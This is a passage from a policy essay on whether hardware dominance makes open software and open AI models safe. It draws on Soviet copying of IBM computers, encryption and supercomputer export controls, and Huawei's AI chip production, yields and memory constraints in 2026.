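The hardware seller keeps the extra $30,000 only if nobody else sells a computer that runs the program. If several makers do, competition pushes the price down and the customer keeps most of the saving. Free software is therefore worth most to a seller whose machines are hard to replace. IBM's machines were harder to replace in 1965 than in 1983.

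IBM returned to free software in December 2000, when it said it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. It sold servers and consulting, and customers who ran Linux didn't have to pay Microsoft or Sun for an operating system.

Nvidia is in a similar position with open models, and its hardware is much harder to replace than IBM's servers were in 2000. It publishes its own models, called Nemotron, and in July 2026 it opposed blanket bans on open weights. A customer who pays nothing for a model has more to spend on chips. Open models also create new buyers, which makes Nvidia less dependent on giant customers such as Google that design their own chips. Nvidia still controls CUDA, the programming tools that tie much AI software to its hardware.

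A hardware seller gains from open models by selling chips to as many users as possible, including Chinese ones. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the American chip controls a failure. A government that relies on chip scarcity to keep open models safe needs Nvidia to turn away customers those models have brought it.

### How the Soviet bloc copied IBM

The Cold War is the best test of whether hardware dominance makes open software safe. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. By 1970 it had built more than 35,000 of them, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). The Soviet Union probably built fewer than 1,000 computers in its own compatible family, the Ural-10.

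In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to build computers that could run IBM's programs, and it persuaded five reluctant East European allies to help. They called the computers Ryad, Russian for "series". The main attraction was the software, on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years.

Goodman thinks the United States had no effective way to withhold this software. Thousands of customers around the world had copies, and several Soviet bloc countries had lawfully bought System/360s, which came with the programs and the right to join IBM's user group. He thinks a serious attempt to withhold the software would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

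#### The shortage of hardware

Building the machines was much harder. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (August 1973) estimated that the programme was at least three years late. The Soviet Union apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred. The table compares the parts needed for 3,000 of the simplest models with what Soviet factories made for all purposes in 1972.

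| Part | Needed for 3,000 Ryads | Estimated Soviet output, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 50–60 million | 30–40 million |
| Magnetic-core memory | 6 billion bits | 2 billion bits |
| Magnetic disk units | 10,000 | negligible |

Military equipment makers wanted the same circuits. The ES-1030, a medium-sized Ryad computer, cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, while a roughly equivalent IBM machine cost about $250,000.

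Goodman reports that most Ryad sites received little more than half the memory planners had intended, which is one reason the bloc adapted fewer of IBM's application programs than it had hoped.

Free software didn't save much time either. The bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) attributes part of the delay to IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of software. It depended on the timing of IBM's own circuits, so Soviet engineers had to write new microcode for theirs. The software was easy to move to good hardware. The well-made East German ES-1040 ran an IBM operating system unchanged, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the cruder ES-1020.

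Published engineering could also mislead people who had never used it. Western journals had praised circuit boards with many layers, and Soviet designers used twelve-layer boards in the ES-1050, a large computer. American engineers typically used no more than four layers for such circuits, because each extra layer meant more faulty boards. The CIA suspected that the Soviet designers hadn't noticed American engineers losing enthusiasm for boards with many layers.

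Davis and Goodman, in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), called the bloc's computer family "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's. A year later, Goodman wrote more carefully that the bloc had copied what IBM's machines did, but not their components or the way IBM manufactured them.

#### After the machines arrived

By 1979 the bloc had several thousand Ryads, and Goodman no longer considered hardware the main limit. The Soviet Union was making more computers than it could maintain. An institute in Uzbekistan had kept an ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated. The institute used its machinery for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. Factory managers earned bonuses for the number of processors they delivered and almost nothing for keeping customers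 satisfied.

The bloc still fell further behind. The CIA estimated that it was about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. The agency expected that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines like those the West had in the early 1970s, a lag of about fifteen years.

Export controls explain some of the Soviet lag. The United States and its allies, coordinating through a committee called COCOM, blocked most of what the Soviet Union needed to mass-produce integrated circuits, though a good deal of Western equipment had still reached Soviet factories by 1973. The Soviet economy was also bad at making and maintaining complicated things, so nobody can say how much smaller the lag would have been without the embargo.

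American dominance in hardware therefore made open software safer in the sense that, for about a decade, an adversary used it late and on a small scale. But the people who went without were mostly civilians. Soviet military users got the best machines and service, and Goodman admits that outsiders knew little about what they did with them. The value of IBM's programs also came from wide use, in thousands of factories and railway yards. A harm that needs only one good machine would have been much harder to prevent.

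### Encryption needed no special hardware

In the early 1990s most personal computers had American-designed processors, but the US government still worried about free software for strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could usually export mass-market encryption only if its keys, the secret numbers that unlock messages, were at most 40 bits long.

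In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program with much longer keys than US export rules normally allowed, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, since the export rules didn't cover printed text. In January 2000 the government lifted most of these restrictions and let people publish encryption source code after notifying officials.

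Encryption shows how free software can cancel an advantage in hardware. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. But someone who switches from a 56-bit to a 128-bit key multiplies the codebreaker's work by

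2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁵⁶ = 2⁷² ≈ 5 × 10²¹,

and the longer key costs him almost nothing. No government has a lead in chips large enough to make up for that.

Open models don't have this extreme advantage over defenders. They resemble PGP only if they are small enough to run on a computer the user already owns. Intelligence agencies also lost access to some messages, so the outcome doesn't show that open encryption was harmless. The government accepted the loss because it couldn't stop the software and American companies wanted to sell products with strong encryption.

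### Supercomputers built from ordinary chips

The US government restricted computer exports by speed, much as it now restricts AI chips. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers faced a lower limit.

President Clinton raised the limit for civilian buyers from that level to 12,300 in 1999. In August 2000 he announced a limit of 28,000 for all buyers in such countries, according to a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The limit rose to 85,000 in January 2001, and a year later President Bush raised it to 190,000. Overall, the limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every fifteen months.

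Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, had explained why such limits were hard to keep. Supercomputers had once depended on custom parts, which few firms made and few people could replace. Some manufacturers had begun to build them from the same processors as ordinary workstations. Factories turned these out in runs of 100,000 or more, tens or hundreds fitted in a suitcase, and shops outside the COCOM countries sold them. (One of the five authors worked at a Russian nuclear-weapons laboratory, so he had an interest in looser controls.)

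In 1994, Goodman and colleagues still saw software as an obstacle. Intel had spent millions of dollars on the proprietary programs that made hundreds of its processors work together, and without them "the hardware is all but useless." That year, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker at a NASA research centre connected 16 ordinary PC processors with standard network cables and ran them on Linux. Others copied the method and shared the programs. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later counted a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

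Free software weakened a hardware control, which is the opposite of what the claim about safety would predict. It let people combine chips that no government could keep from them. Clusters of these chips had slow network links, so they did badly at tasks in which the processors must constantly exchange data. Someone running many separate copies of an AI model doesn't have that problem.

#### How long a speed limit protects

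In a 1995 Stanford study, Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart tried to find the lowest computer speed that governments could still control. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and expected the figure to reach 7,000 by 1997. According to GAO, they concluded that trying to control anything slower than 7,000 would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective. But they also found that many American national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. Critics said the study had too little evidence about what foreign buyers could get.

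The same reasoning gives the useful life of a control:

years of protection = doubling time × log₂(speed the task needs ÷ speed anyone can get).

If anyone could get 4,500 MTOPS in 1995 and that figure doubled every two years, a task that needed 10,000 MTOPS would have stayed out of public reach for 2.3 years. A task that needed a thousand times the available speed would have stayed out of reach for 20 years. With AI models the period is shorter than this calculation suggests, because better models also reduce the speed that a given task needs. This doesn't apply when the task is to outdo a rival whose own computers keep improving.

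In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer listed three conditions for an effective export control policy. An important security problem must require fast computers, hostile countries must have the skill to work on it, and the computers must have features that make them controllable. When the Commerce Department released the study, it stressed how fast the technology was changing. According to Georgia Tech's entry for the book, the study was much of the basis for the looser rules of 1999.

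GAO's *Export Controls* found in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons, US officials hadn't identified how particular countries might use high-performance computers for defence, or how fast the computers would have to be. Officials could say what speed was hard to control, but not what a given limit would prevent. The rules also began to cover ordinary computers. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer as a supercomputer because the export rules restricted its sale to some countries.

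### China's supercomputers after 2015

In February 2015 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, which it believed were doing nuclear-weapons work. It then refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that had been the world's fastest since June 2013.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and ran a version of Linux. On Linpack, the arithmetic test that decides the ranking, it reached 93 quadrillion operations a second, compared with Tianhe-2's 34 quadrillion. Tianhe-2 got its upgrade too, with Chinese-designed chips in place of the Intel ones, and reached 61 quadrillion by 2018.

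The refusal probably didn't cause TaihuLight. Its designers had put an earlier processor from the same line into a supercomputer in 2011, and sixteen months is very little time to design a processor, make 40,960 of them and get them working. The refusal may have brought the project more money and political support, but it did not keep China from having the world's fastest computer.

TaihuLight performed less well on work that depends on memory. On HPCG, a test that makes the processors fetch data constantly, it reached 0.37 quadrillion operations a second, about 0.3% of its theoretical maximum. The older Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 quadrillion. The Chinese designers had caught up in arithmetic but not in memory performance, which matters more for running a language model.

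Even so, TaihuLight shows how long hardware stays useful. Each processor had 32 GB of memory and could read about 136 GB a second. It could therefore hold a 15 GB model such as Qwen3.6 27B and, by the earlier formula, generate at most nine tokens a second. If somebody adapted the software, TaihuLight could in principle run 40,960 copies, one on each processor, of a model that Alibaba released ten years later.

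The Commerce Department blocked one American company's finished chips but left China able to make its own. A supercomputer project with enough space, electricity and money can also use somewhat outdated chips, making up for their slowness by installing more of them. The controls since 2022 extend to chipmaking machines.

### An open chip design without a factory

Some of the designs behind chips are now open too. RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, is an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor understands. Anyone may design a processor around it without paying Arm or Intel. Its governing body moved to Switzerland in 2020, partly because members worried about American trade restrictions. In 2023 some members of Congress asked the government to restrict American work on RISC-V.

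The Soviet bloc copied the System/360's instruction set for free, but knowing which commands a processor should execute didn't help it make reliable circuits or enough memory. Similarly, RISC-V lets a Chinese company avoid a foreign licence but doesn't provide a factory, lithography machines or HBM.

An open instruction set could still help a country that has factories. Its companies can share programs and designs, as Linux users do, instead of each developing their own. This would help more with ordinary processors than with AI chips, where the harder problems are manufacturing and memory.

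### What Linux did for American hardware

In one respect, the Ryad programme supports the claim that openness sustained American dominance. By copying IBM, the Soviet bloc committed itself to staying compatible with designs that IBM kept changing. IBM had replaced the System/360 with the System/370 before Ryads reached customers in any number, and the bloc then set out to copy the System/370 too. The CIA expected the policy to bring Soviet machines closer to IBM's in design while they fell further behind in time.

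But free software could help IBM's competitors too. RCA and several Japanese companies adopted the System/360's design so that IBM's customers could switch without rewriting their programs, and Goodman judged the Japanese companies the most successful at this. IBM still supplied about two thirds of the large general-purpose computers in the United States in the late 1970s, which Goodman attributed to its service and attention to customers.

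Linux is even less tied to one maker, because programmers can adapt it to almost any processor, and this makes it easier for customers to change suppliers. It helped Intel in the 2000s, when companies moved from expensive Unix machines to cheap servers with Intel chips. Most of the companies that lost business, such as Sun, were American too. Linux later spread to phones as the base of Google's Android, which runs mostly on processors that follow the designs of Arm, a British company. Since November 2017, all 500 of the world's fastest computers have run Linux, including the Chinese ones.

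American companies gained a great deal from open software, but mainly as users. Google and Amazon built huge services on Linux without owning it.

#### The case for American open models

Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* calls openly released software a cornerstone of American dominance in technology and points out that nearly every app and website uses some. It applies this history to AI, arguing that few countries can afford to train a leading model, so most will build on one that somebody else has published. The article expects the country that supplies that model to gain security advantages, and says China will be the supplier if the United States restricts its own open models.

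Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives some evidence that this is happening. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and that people have made more than 200,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen family. The article concedes that downloads aren't the same as products or revenue.

The Linux precedent supports only part of this argument. American companies benefited from Linux because they could build on open software, even though it began in Finland. Similarly, an American company can profit from a Chinese open model, and so can Nvidia if the model runs on its chips. But a model's developer also decides what goes into its training and which hardware it runs best on. If most of the world used models tuned for Chinese chips, American hardware companies would lose one of their advantages.

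#### Are AI chips harder to copy?

A supporter of chip controls can reply that the Linux era is a poor guide because AI chips require specialized lithography and memory, which makes them harder to copy than the processors of that time.

The Soviet Union couldn't copy the processors of its time. According to Goodman and colleagues, its factories never reliably mass-produced chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns, a size that allowed about 30,000 transistors per chip. Western chips had more than a million. Controls on supercomputers still weakened in the 1990s, because foreign buyers could order processors from a shop instead of copying them.

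A stronger argument for hardware controls is that AI chips are harder to buy than the processors of the 1990s, because they are scarce, expensive and mostly sold to large data centres. But controlling them protects only against uses that need them, and gaming cards and laptops with a lot of memory are today's equivalent of the ordinary 1990s workstation.

### What made controls last or fail

The table compares the conditions that mattered in these cases with the position of AI chips in late 2026.

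| Condition for a lasting control | Earlier cases | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The harm needs more than ordinary hardware | True for some nuclear-weapons work, false for encryption | True for an army or mass surveillance, false for small models |
| Users can't combine ordinary parts instead | False for many supercomputer tasks after 1994 | Mostly true for training large models, often false for running separate copies |
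| Using the hardware requires closed software | Partly true until Linux clusters spread | Mostly false, since free programs run models on many kinds of chip |
| The governments of all the main suppliers cooperate | Mostly true under COCOM | Mostly true |
| The target can't make a good enough substitute | True of the Soviet Union for years, false of China's supercomputers in 2016 | True of the best chips, but less so of chips for running models |

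The embargo on the Soviet bloc met more of these conditions than the later controls did, and it coincided with the longest lag. But Soviet planning also held the bloc back. The United States can't count on a similar weakness in China, whose companies already export electronics worldwide and have to satisfy their customers.

The closest parallel between AI chips and the Soviet case is the supply chain, which still runs through a few countries that mostly follow American policy. Software is a weaker barrier than it was then. Soviet programmers spent years adapting IBM's operating systems, whereas someone who downloads an open model can also download free programs to run it on Nvidia, AMD or Apple hardware, often within days of the model's release.

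Commercial pressure also makes controls less likely to last. American computer companies spent the 1990s arguing that limits on ordinary machines cost them sales without improving security, and five increases in the MTOPS limit followed. Limits on AI chips have begun to rise too. Since January 2026, the US government has been willing to consider sales to China of chips about four times as fast as its 2023 threshold. As these limits rise, Chinese buyers depend less on what their own country can make.

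## What changes as China makes its own AI chips

Chinese factories now make AI chips, regardless of what the United States allows to be exported. They shipped more than a million in 2026, many of them designed by Huawei, so the United States and its allies no longer fully control the supply. But the Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's, and there are too few to meet even China's demand. That shortage is more likely to stop a hostile user who needs a hundred thousand chips than one who needs a dozen.

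### From silicon to finished chip

A factory makes an AI chip by printing circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer. It cuts the wafer into pieces, called dies, and discards the ones that don't work. A packaging plant then joins the working dies to memory made by another company.

Huawei relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to make its Ascend chips. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it uses an older kind whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. This light can't print the finest details in one exposure, so SMIC builds up a layer from several, and a slight misalignment between them can ruin the circuit. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese-made EUV machines until after 2030.

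China has made more progress with simpler machines. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment as saying its machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers. These are "dry" machines, which print coarser patterns than the immersion machines SMIC needs for its best chips.

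#### Yield

The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects fall on the wafer at random, then

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²),

so large dies fail much more often than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm² with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each. At that defect rate, only 18% of them would work. The new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², of which 35% would work. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer would then provide enough good dies for 31 of the newer chips, compared with 9 of the older ones. This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller.

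SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) says they are much worse than TSMC's on equivalent processes, and that SMIC wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies about 20,000 now. On the assumptions above, a million Ascend 950s would take 32,000 wafers, or about seven weeks of current production. It could take longer, because the same factories also make phone chips and the real yield may be lower than assumed, but wafer production doesn't look like the tightest limit.

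#### Memory

The tightest limit on China's production of AI chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that these chips need. One bad die can spoil a whole stack. Since December 2024 the United States has barred the three big suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, from selling HBM to China.

CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to replace them. It has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports yields of 20 to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

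Before the ban, Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million HBM stacks, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Smuggled memory is still available, typically at several times the price elsewhere, according to Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*.

Huawei says it has designed two kinds of HBM for the Ascend 950 but doesn't say who makes them. Epoch suspects that the kind in the 950PR, the version Huawei launched first, isn't really HBM. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. If Epoch is right, Huawei has avoided the HBM shortage for about half of its 2026 chips by using slower memory.

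#### Packaging

China is stronger at packaging. Its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and US controls don't cover many of the machines that bond one die directly to another. CXMT's new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, worth at least $2.5 billion, is due to be ready by the end of 2026.

Huawei wants to use this strength to make up for its lack of EUV machines. It plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, which would fit more transistors into the same area. But a stack works only if every layer works. In Epoch AI's illustration, half of the two-layer stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei is starting with phones and doesn't expect to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030.

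### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI has published detailed estimates of Huawei's chip output. It converts each chip's arithmetic speed into a number of H100s, so that slow and fast chips are measured on the same scale.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
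| Computing power in 2028, in H100s, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

In 2026, Huawei makes a respectable share of the two companies' chips but less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. Huawei's chip count is fairly well supported. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) cites a Chinese count of 812,000 for 2025.

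The forecast for 2028 is less certain, and it may understate what Huawei could supply for running models. It leaves out chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's 2026 units and include the 950PR, by Epoch's account. It also measures arithmetic, whereas a private user mostly needs memory bandwidth. By Epoch's figures for each type of chip, Huawei's total 2026 output has about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or roughly 5% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's output.

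Smuggling wouldn't close the gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch thinks Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

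### More orders than chips

In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, based on data Huawei had collected. The company provided no figures to support this, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. For the first half of the year, the research firm IDC put Nvidia ahead, with 678,000 chips (34% of the market) to Huawei's 572,000 (28%) (Baptista and Pan, 2026, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Both claims could be true if Huawei overtook Nvidia during the summer. To reach Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half.

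Forecasts for all of 2026 favour the Chinese companies more strongly, but they differ. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to about 8% and Huawei's to reach 50%. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a June forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that foreign suppliers would keep 21% of the AI server market. Another TrendForce forecast, for high-end AI chips, puts the foreign share at roughly 10%. IDC's first-half figures make the lowest of these numbers look doubtful, although the forecasters may treat unofficial imports differently.

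A large market share also doesn't mean that Chinese buyers have enough chips. In Huawei (2026), the company's summary of the September interview, Xu says Huawei can't meet demand in China and so has no plans for a full expansion abroad. It supplies small quantities to several countries where demand is very strong.

The shortage has raised prices. By September, Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the Ascend 950DT, its most advanced AI chip, up 20 to 50% from two months earlier, according to Mint's sources. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the older 910C from 90,000 to more than 110,000. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which would give it the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it gives about half as much as the B300.

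DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Huawei might need more than a year to fill the order, because memory shortages could limit production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. Epoch estimates production at 320,000. Huawei also says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards. If those are also 950DTs, the two projects would need more chips than Huawei can make in a year.

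Huawei has brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters. The new date is the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). An earlier launch helps only if Huawei can get enough memory for the chips.

### Why running models moves to Chinese chips first

DeepSeek intends to use the 160,000 chips mainly to run its models and has no current plans to train models on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind. Chinese companies have several reasons to switch to Chinese chips for running models before they switch for training.

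When a provider runs many separate copies of a model, a failed chip interrupts only one of them. In a large training run, a few slow or broken chips can hold up tens of thousands of others. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 94 million hours on H100s. The 950DT is about half as fast, so

94 million ÷ 0.505 ÷ 2,160 hours ≈ 86,000 chips

would have to work together for 90 days. This assumes that they achieve the same share of their maximum speed as H100s, which they probably wouldn't.

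Running a model also has two stages that suit different chips. Reading a request needs relatively little memory bandwidth, and Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slower memory, for this stage. Writing the answer depends on bandwidth, and the 950DT's memory delivers 4 TB a second, slightly more than an H100's. Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for writing answers.

Software is another obstacle to training. Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Software is less of an obstacle to running a finished model, because engineers can adapt it to the model once and then use it for months. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch of V4 in April 2026, and Ascend systems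 could run it on the first day.

Training on domestic chips may not stay far behind. The delivery company Meituan said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 of them. Xu says tests of the 950DT have gone well and expects many Chinese developers to train models on it from 2027. Huawei is also trying to compensate for weak chips by using more of them, as the designers of the supercomputer TaihuLight did. Its new systems connect up to 8,192 chips, although congestion can delay data moving between distant parts of such a system.

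Chinese developers will still have much less computing power than American ones for some years if Epoch's estimates are right. Chip scarcity could therefore keep open models weaker for longer than it could stop people from running them.

### A thousand copies of Kimi K3

Suppose a Chinese state agency wants to run a thousand copies of Kimi K3. Each copy needs 1.6 TB of memory for the weights, plus some for the text in progress. The table rounds the number of chips up to whole groups of eight. It uses Epoch's estimates of Huawei's output, including the assumption that the 950DTs made in 2026 have 96 GB of memory rather than the 144 GB of the larger version.

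| Chip | Memory | Chips per copy | Chips for 1,000 copies | Output in 2026 | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 16 | 16,000 | 750,000 | 2.1% |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 16 | 16,000 | 430,000 | 3.7% |
| Ascend 950DT | 96 GB | 24 | 24,000 | 320,000 | 7.5% |

The agency would need only one of the three types. Sixteen thousand 950PRs are about 1% of Huawei's annual chip output, and a smaller share of China's, since Alibaba, Cambricon and others also make chips. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips were used to run K3, they could hold about 87,000 copies.

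The copies wouldn't be very slow either. Sixteen 950PRs can together read 25.6 TB a second, and K3 reads about 56 GB per token, so one user could get at most 457 tokens a second. Moving data between the chips would reduce this a lot, but even a tenth of that speed is much faster than anyone reads. At 80,000 yuan each, the 16 cards cost about $190,000, less than a third of the earlier price for 24 H100s.

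The larger uses of computing power take a more noticeable share of this supply. If Ascend chips ran as close to their theoretical speed as H100s do, then by the earlier estimates, 10,000 attempted intrusions a day would take 0.9% of the computing power of the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Watching a million cameras would take 5%, and helping a million military staff 15%. The Chinese government could reserve that much for its military, but companies such as DeepSeek would then wait longer for their chips.

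### Who escapes foreign denial

US chip controls probably no longer constrain state-backed users in China for most purposes. A government hacking group needs a few dozen chips at most, and the US government cannot stop it from getting Chinese-made ones. The Chinese army is in a stronger position than when it depended on Nvidia, but the chip shortage still limits how much it can do.

Chinese-made chips help a hostile user outside China only if a Chinese company sells them to him or uses them to host a model for him. Even Huawei's small exports matter, because 1,000 950PR chips could hold 62 copies of K3. That would be plenty for another government's hackers, but its army would need far more.

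Hosting could matter sooner, because the chips don't have to leave China. At 30% of their maximum speed, DeepSeek's 160,000 950DTs could process about 80 trillion tokens a day with V4 Flash. By the earlier estimate, the whole Vapor Panda campaign would have used at most 280 billion tokens, which the cluster could process in about five minutes. With a domestic supply of chips, DeepSeek can offer its service more cheaply and widely than export controls would otherwise allow, including to customers outside China. DeepSeek could still turn hackers away, but that decision would be up to the company or the Chinese government.

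### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, argues that American controls gave Huawei its market. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, which brings Huawei revenue and exposes faults in its hardware and software. Epoch AI, which mostly disagrees with Huang, accepts that this could help CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips, improve faster. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model so that Huawei could tune its systems.

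*US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, similarly argues that years of tightening controls have accelerated the growth of an independent industry. It cites SMIC's profits, which more than doubled in the third quarter. Profits are weak evidence for this. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the quarter's unexpected growth to supporting chips for AI systems, such as controllers and specialty memory. CXMT went from a nine-month loss of $785 million in 2025 to a profit of $19.6 billion in 2026, but during a shortage that raised memory prices for everyone.

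The change in forecasts is more persuasive. In December 2025 TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the high-end market in 2026, and it later raised this to nearly 90%. Beijing's own policy is part of the reason. By the time Washington agreed to sales of the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips and making them seek approval for the Nvidia chips they could lawfully import. A government that wants its own chip industry might have done this anyway, though the controls gave it a good reason. Xu says that Chinese people won't accept others deciding whether they can buy certain products.

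The case against Huang is that the controls have limited how many chips China can make, whatever share of its market those chips fill. Epoch says the controls have made competition "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which suggests that much of the apparent substitution in 2025 relied on foreign parts. As its stockpiles of those parts run out, Huawei depends more on the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, neither of which can buy the best chipmaking machines.

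IDC's figures partly support this view. In the first half of 2026, shipments of graphics processors in China fell by 26% to 991,000, while shipments of other AI chips, nearly all of them Chinese, rose by almost 80% to just over a million. Chinese suppliers more than made up for the fall, but total shipments grew by only about 5% during a boom in demand. IDC expects them to grow by 19% over the full year.

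Both sides may be right, because they are mostly talking about different controls. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia, while a ban on lithography machines and HBM reduces what Huawei can make for them. If the aim were only to slow down Huawei, the United States might do best to sell China plenty of Nvidia chips but withhold the machines. However, that would give a Chinese hacking group or army more computing power immediately, while China's domestic supply would be weaker only several years later.

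For someone worried about misuse, the choice between restricting finished chips and slowing Chinese chipmaking depends on how long the dangerous period will last. If defences will be much better by 2030, it makes sense to restrict finished chips now and accept a stronger Huawei later. If the danger from military use will keep growing for decades, slowing Chinese chipmaking may be worth more. Nobody can say how much the chip ban has sped up Huawei's growth, because that would require knowing how Huawei would have grown if China had kept buying from Nvidia.

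### A world with two suppliers

The United States can keep chips from a buyer only if China also refuses to sell to them. At present Beijing hardly has to decide whether to export, because Chinese companies want all the chips Huawei makes. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe shortage of capacity to last until the middle or second half of 2028, and thinks computing chips may stay scarce after that. Large exports during the shortage would leave Chinese developers with fewer chips.

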